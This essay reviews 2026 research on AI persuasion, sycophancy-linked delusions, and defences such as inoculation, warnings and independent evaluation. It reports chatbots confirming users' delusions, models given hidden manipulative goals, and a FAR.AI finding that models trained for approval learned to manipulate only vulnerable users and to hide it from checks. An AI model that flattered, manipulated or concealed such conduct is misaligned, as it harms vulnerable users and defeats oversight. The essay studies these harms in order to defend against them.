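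AI can persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with an AI chat on a neutral subject, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The fact-heavy approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures, and across the different versions, effects on opinion and on signing had no detectable correlation. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so the AI mainly got people to act on a view they already held. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those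 who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. When researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

These actions show that AI persuasion can go beyond the verbal agreement that the door-in-the-face technique produces. But they are small actions, so they don't show that a chatbot could talk someone into a crime.

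Google DeepMind has tested one of its own models for manipulation, meaning influence that gets around a person's reasoning. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told it to use manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive in another. The control group read cards slanted towards one choice. Across 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a conversation with few obvious tricks may still influence a person.

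By December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released later generations of models than the ones in these experiments. The newer models may be only modestly more persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the Science paper that using ten times more computing power in training adds only about 1.6 points. But size alone is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training, and Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories about twice as effectively as the standard GPT-4o had with an earlier group of participants.

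### Months instead of minutes

The cases that people call AI psychosis look very different from these experiments. In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, the investor in the Futurism story, posted on X about a hidden system that he said was harming him and others, with screenshots of ChatGPT's replies as evidence. The replies resembled entries from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site of stories written as secret case files. A language model trained on many such stories can easily continue in the same style, and Lewis appeared to take the result as confirmation. It isn't clear from his posts what state he was in before these exchanges began.

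The writer Blake Dodge has argued that people who develop delusions while using chatbots were already ill. If so, the chatbot may only have revealed the illness. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them would develop delusions in any given month whatever software they used. A few striking stories therefore can't show that AI is making delusions more common.

Some of the people affected give a different account. Eugene Torres, whose case the New York Times reported, had a delusional episode while talking to ChatGPT, but he and his mother say he had no history of mental illness that would explain it. Clinicians, including the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, have linked long chatbot conversations to delusions and subsequent harm. These reports can't establish whether the delusions or the conversations came first. But Dodge's point, even if it is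 true of most cases, doesn't rule out that the chatbot made an existing illness worse. It could plausibly do so by agreeing with a frightened person in the middle of the night.

Sycophancy is the most likely way for this to happen. Developers have commonly trained chatbots by collecting people's judgements of different replies, building a model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and rewarding the chatbot for replies that score well. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training can reward agreement over accuracy. The chatbots in the experiments argued for a set conclusion, whereas a sycophantic chatbot repeats the user's own suspicion or hope with more confidence. The user then builds on that answer, and the next reply starts from there. Something similar seems to have happened in the transcript that Lopez studied.

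Researchers from OpenAI and MIT came closer than most to testing longer use, in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on measures such as loneliness and dependence, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial also didn't test for delusions.

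### How a rare harm adds up

The best evidence on how often ordinary chats go wrong comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had an AI model read the conversations and rate each for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality. A "severe" rating meant that Claude had, for instance, confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

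Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Sycophantic agreement was the most common mechanism in the moderate and severe cases. In some of the worst cases, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" while they added more people to the plot. Claude supported other users' beliefs that they were prophets or gods. Users usually sought this agreement, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, such as users handing over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

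A rate of 0.076%, or 76 in every 100,000 conversations, would produce 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider that volume conservative for a large service. An individual can therefore be quite safe in any one chat even if the total number of cases is large enough to matter to a health service.

The 76,000 are conversations, though, not people, and one person in a bad month could account for dozens. They include any conversation that could severely distort someone's beliefs, whether or not it did. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one in 0.048% of chats, and they think the true figure is higher because people don't always come back to report what happened. The measured rate of severe chats could also be too high. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more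 than 95% of the time, but severe chats are so rare that even a few false alarms matter. If the AI wrongly marked one harmless chat in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the measured rate.

The study gives Dodge's argument some support. Potential harm was more common when users seemed vulnerable, for example because they were in a crisis, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The study also found that people gave a thumbs up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others. According to Anthropic's summary, approval dropped below normal once users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they seemed to regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them kept rating their conversations favourably. Yin and Heng would predict this, and it means that a company can't treat customer satisfaction as evidence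 that nothing is wrong.

### The missing experiment

A randomised study that follows people for months while they use current models would settle most of this. Anthropic calls for randomised trials, interviews with users and research that covers more than one session, and Hackenburg and colleagues want to know whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they measured. Researchers could give some volunteers the ordinary product and others a version trained to disagree more readily, and ask a third group to cut down their use. This design avoids giving anyone a chatbot designed to delude them, which would be unethical. Researchers would need to assess everyone's mental health at the start, which is the only way to test Dodge's claim, and interviewers who don't know which group a person was in should check for false beliefs at the end.

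Such a study would have to be big. Suppose that over a year one user in 1,000 developed a serious delusion with the less agreeable version and two in 1,000 with the ordinary one. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A university would struggle to recruit that many people and keep them for a year, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need only a tiny fraction of the people who use its product each day.

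## Whether personal defences are enough

Until a company runs a study like that, people have to choose their defences based on smaller experiments. The defence with the longest record is inoculation, also called prebunking. It means showing people a weakened example of a manipulation technique so that they resist it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to William McGuire, who drew the analogy with vaccines in 1961. Modern versions include Bad News, a game in which the player produces misinformation, and 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating. Researchers ran the videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million people saw.

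The benefits are real but modest. In the YouTube trial, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences built into chat software, cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable content from unreliable without making them distrust everything. The lack of general distrust matters because people who call every headline false will catch all the fakes without judging any better. But in five other studies, with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

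Protection also fades, though reminders help it last. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people, which found that texts and videos can stay effective for a month, while the effect of games seems to wear off sooner. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game had gone after two months, but lasted at least three months when researchers kept testing the players.

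Critical-thinking courses take longer and have a moderate effect. When Philip Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results in 2015, the average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained student ahead of about 62% of untrained ones. Those results are mostly scores on reasoning tests, and there is little evidence on whether the skill helps against real manipulation. The evidence on inoculation has a similar gap. Most of it comes from posts, articles and videos, whereas a chatbot can mix manipulation with useful help, and the user has to respond during the conversation.

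### Warnings about the chatbot

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their view of housing policy or another political subject. Some of them first read a short warning that language models can sound confident while giving only one side, and that somebody may have prompted them to persuade. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% without significantly lowering people's trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The reduction was small in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers measured it straight after the conversation.

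Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults, but it depended on what people learned. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The label made no real difference because nearly everyone had already realised the chatbot was AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

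An ordinary user can't look those instructions up, so this defence relies on somebody else's honesty. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is easier to use alone, because a person only has to remember it. Neither experiment tested whether remembering the warning long afterwards works as well as reading it just before the conversation.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson, a game in which people play a language model during its training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the replies that earn a higher reward. Afterwards, 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, solicited money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot than people who had watched a video about the history of AI. The sample was small,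 so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Sycophancy is harder to guard against. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a constant banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than those without the banner did, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise. The results don't rule out that the warning made people slightly less sure they were right, but Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a false sense of protection.

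A warning about persuasion prepares people to resist opposing claims, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them, so they have nothing to argue against. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the influence comes partly from feeling understood, and the banner didn't reduce that feeling. Users are also unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Since sycophancy is the most likely way for a chatbot to lead someone into a delusion, warnings seem to be least effective against the most serious harm.

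### Cues that mean something else

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why people's ordinary caution might fail. Listeners continually check what they hear for reasons to doubt it, such as hesitation or a motive to mislead, and provisionally accept it if they find none. In people, the signs of a good source take time or effort to produce. Somebody who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, and somebody who listens patiently is giving up time. A language model is just as fluent when it is wrong, and it can respond patiently without giving up anything.

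Maynard calls features such as a chatbot's fluency and its lack of a commission to earn "honest non-signals". They are real, so there is no lie to detect, but they don't carry the information they would carry about a human. People learned during the twentieth century to discount advertising, partly because they could see that the advertiser wanted to sell them something, whereas a chatbot seems only to be helping.

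Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested this hypothesis directly. He expects explicit warnings to restore people's vigilance, which fits the political experiments better than the one on sycophancy. He also speculates that sophisticated users could be at greater risk, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem. A programmer may catch every invented function name but miss how the chatbot framed the task. Experience could equally make such users better judges, and Maynard leaves the question open.

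### The company of one dissenter

If people can't rely on noticing manipulation themselves, another person may help. The best evidence dates from 1951, when the psychologist Solomon Asch reported experiments in which participants matched lines by length while a majority of their group gave wrong answers. Participants facing a unanimous majority made errors in about a third of their answers. This fell to 10.4% when the group included a second real participant, and to 5.5% when Asch planted an ally who always answered correctly.

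An ally helped even when wrong. In a later version, the dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and errors still dropped to 9%. But when an ally joined the majority halfway through, errors rose back to 28.5%.

Most of Asch's participants could see the right answer, and the ally made it easier to say so. A person who has spent weeks with a chatbot may sincerely believe what it told them, which makes a friend's job harder. The LessWrong reviewer who doubted superpersuasion looked for, but didn't find, studies of whether friends or relatives can talk someone out of beliefs that AI has reinforced. The 2026 experiments on warnings didn't test this, because each participant faced the chatbot alone.

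Alterman's *Cognitive security is now as important as basic literacy* gives an anecdote about "Bob", an intelligent man over 60 with a background in robotics, who is paid to run investigations and had fallen for what Alterman calls an AI parasite. After a conversation about it, Bob wrote that he was embarrassed to have been "fooled so completely". This suggests that talking could help, but people whose friends failed to reach them are less likely to tell their stories. Keeping a friend who disagrees with you is still an easy precaution, and it has other benefits.

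### When caution becomes a closed mind

Defences against manipulation can also make people resist legitimate appeals and accurate corrections. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who had played the training game were less likely to fall for the dubious request, but they were also somewhat less likely to give to Save the Children. Those who did donate gave more. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots could reduce false beliefs about as well as they could create them. A warning that halved both effects would leave some people with false beliefs that a chatbot could have talked them out of.

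The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay defending "epistemic learned helplessness", the habit of refusing to be moved by arguments one can't check. He had been convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and then by the rebuttals. He stopped being swayed after reading other cranks, many of them nearly as persuasive, whose theories couldn't all be true. He concluded that in such fields he could learn almost nothing from finding an argument convincing, because he would have found a bad one equally convincing, and that he should stay with the experts.

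This is excellent advice for someone facing a chatbot that produces claims faster than anyone can check them. It works for Alexander because he still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and gives it up mainly for elaborate arguments in subjects he knows little about. He also relies on experts being willing to test strange arguments, since otherwise the consensus could not improve.

Suspicion of people does more harm than suspicion of arguments. A 2025 LessWrong guide to paranoia treats it as an understandable response to surroundings in which others may be controlling what one sees. The economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market shows how suspicion can backfire. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the price of a good one, so honest sellers withdraw their cars, and the buyers' suspicion becomes more accurate. Similarly, if a person treats every criticism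 as an attack, friends with honest objections could stop making them.

The problem came up in the discussion under *Here's the exit*, a LessWrong post in which a user called Valentine told readers frightened of AI that they could get out of the fear. Part of that discussion was about people who see attacks that are not there. The post itself is a good test for anyone's cogsec. In it, a stranger explains the reader's deepest worry as a symptom, which Lopez's rule about self-image would forbid. A manipulator might well write the same thing, but so might somebody who was right.

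Resisting persuasion turns into resisting correction when a person can no longer find out that they are wrong. Waiting a day before accepting an idea, or asking someone unconnected to its source, still leaves room for correction. But a person who decides that anyone arguing for the idea must be manipulative will treat all further evidence for it as part of the manipulation. Alterman wants people to feel disgust towards AI parasites, as they do towards rats and roaches. Disgust would keep people away from some bad conversations, but it is a poor way to identify them.

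### Protection through the AI systems

In a May 2026 essay, Jacob Steinhardt asks what the makers of AI should have to show. He defines cognitive security as people's ability "to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". He writes that many of the people AI has harmed so far were already vulnerable, including children and the elderly. But he also points to an ordinary professional, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup, who joined a video call with deepfaked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues and sent the scammers $25.6 million in 15 transactions. He expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone.

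Personal defences may not be enough, partly because AI companies handle so much human conversation. Steinhardt estimates that ChatGPT handles 25 billion words a day, based on 2.5 billion messages and an assumed 10 words in each. A person who speaks about 15,000 words a day would need about 4,500 years to say as much. Governments, advertisers, and developers who want people to keep chatting also have reasons to exploit any weaknesses AI finds in people.

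The sum measures a model's exposure rather than its skill, since the model learns from those messages only if its maker trains it on them. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how such training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded language models for getting a thumbs up from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else, and attempts to prevent this often just made the manipulation harder to detect. A sensible person could try such a chatbot, find nothing wrong, and recommend it to a vulnerable friend.

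This is the strongest argument against leaving the job to individuals, because even a careful user can't see what the chatbot does to somebody else. Steinhardt wants independent evaluators to test AI systems for their effects on people's minds. Large studies with volunteers would establish the facts and measure long-term harm, while simulated users would let evaluators test many models quickly. He also wants companies to disclose the incentives they use in training and how their models behave in long conversations, and the law to be clearer about who is liable when AI causes harm. Liability could matter a good deal because it would give companies a reason to consider more than their users' ratings.

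Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, that information alone did not reduce persuasion. They suggest also disclosing the chatbot's purpose, and making the disclosure binding and open to audit because a dishonest operator could misstate that purpose.

Rules for the large companies would still leave gaps, because a propagandist can download an open model and train it privately. Steinhardt's programme best fits the widely used chatbots, where he sees unusual political support. He says child-safety advocates were the main group that blocked a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the United States, and he expects them to back independent testing.

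One reader of the essay objected to the definition, arguing that people have never controlled their beliefs. They have some influence over them, the reader said, but so do mentors, friends, advertising and propaganda, and much of that influence does them good. The objection is right about the word "control", since the definition taken literally would count every good teacher as a security threat. But the reader also asked that people know about, and consent to, content designed to change their beliefs. That standard is close to what Steinhardt wants from transparency, and evaluators could check whether it is met.

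Others doubted that long-term tests on people were feasible. One reply pointed to an experiment that had managed something similar by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to stop using the site. The more awkward objection was that if simulated users accurately predicted how AI affects people, a company could train a model on them until it became a skilled manipulator. The researchers in the FAR.AI talk had, in effect, done this by accident.

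Steinhardt takes the risk seriously but thinks it is small. His simulations would cover only short-term reactions, and a large company that wanted to exploit those could already experiment on its own users. Independent evaluators have no users to experiment on, so they gain more from a simulation, which also lets them compare models under the same conditions. This is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but it is less reassuring about a government or a fraud ring that has no popular chatbot to experiment with, so evaluators have a reason not to publish their best simulations.
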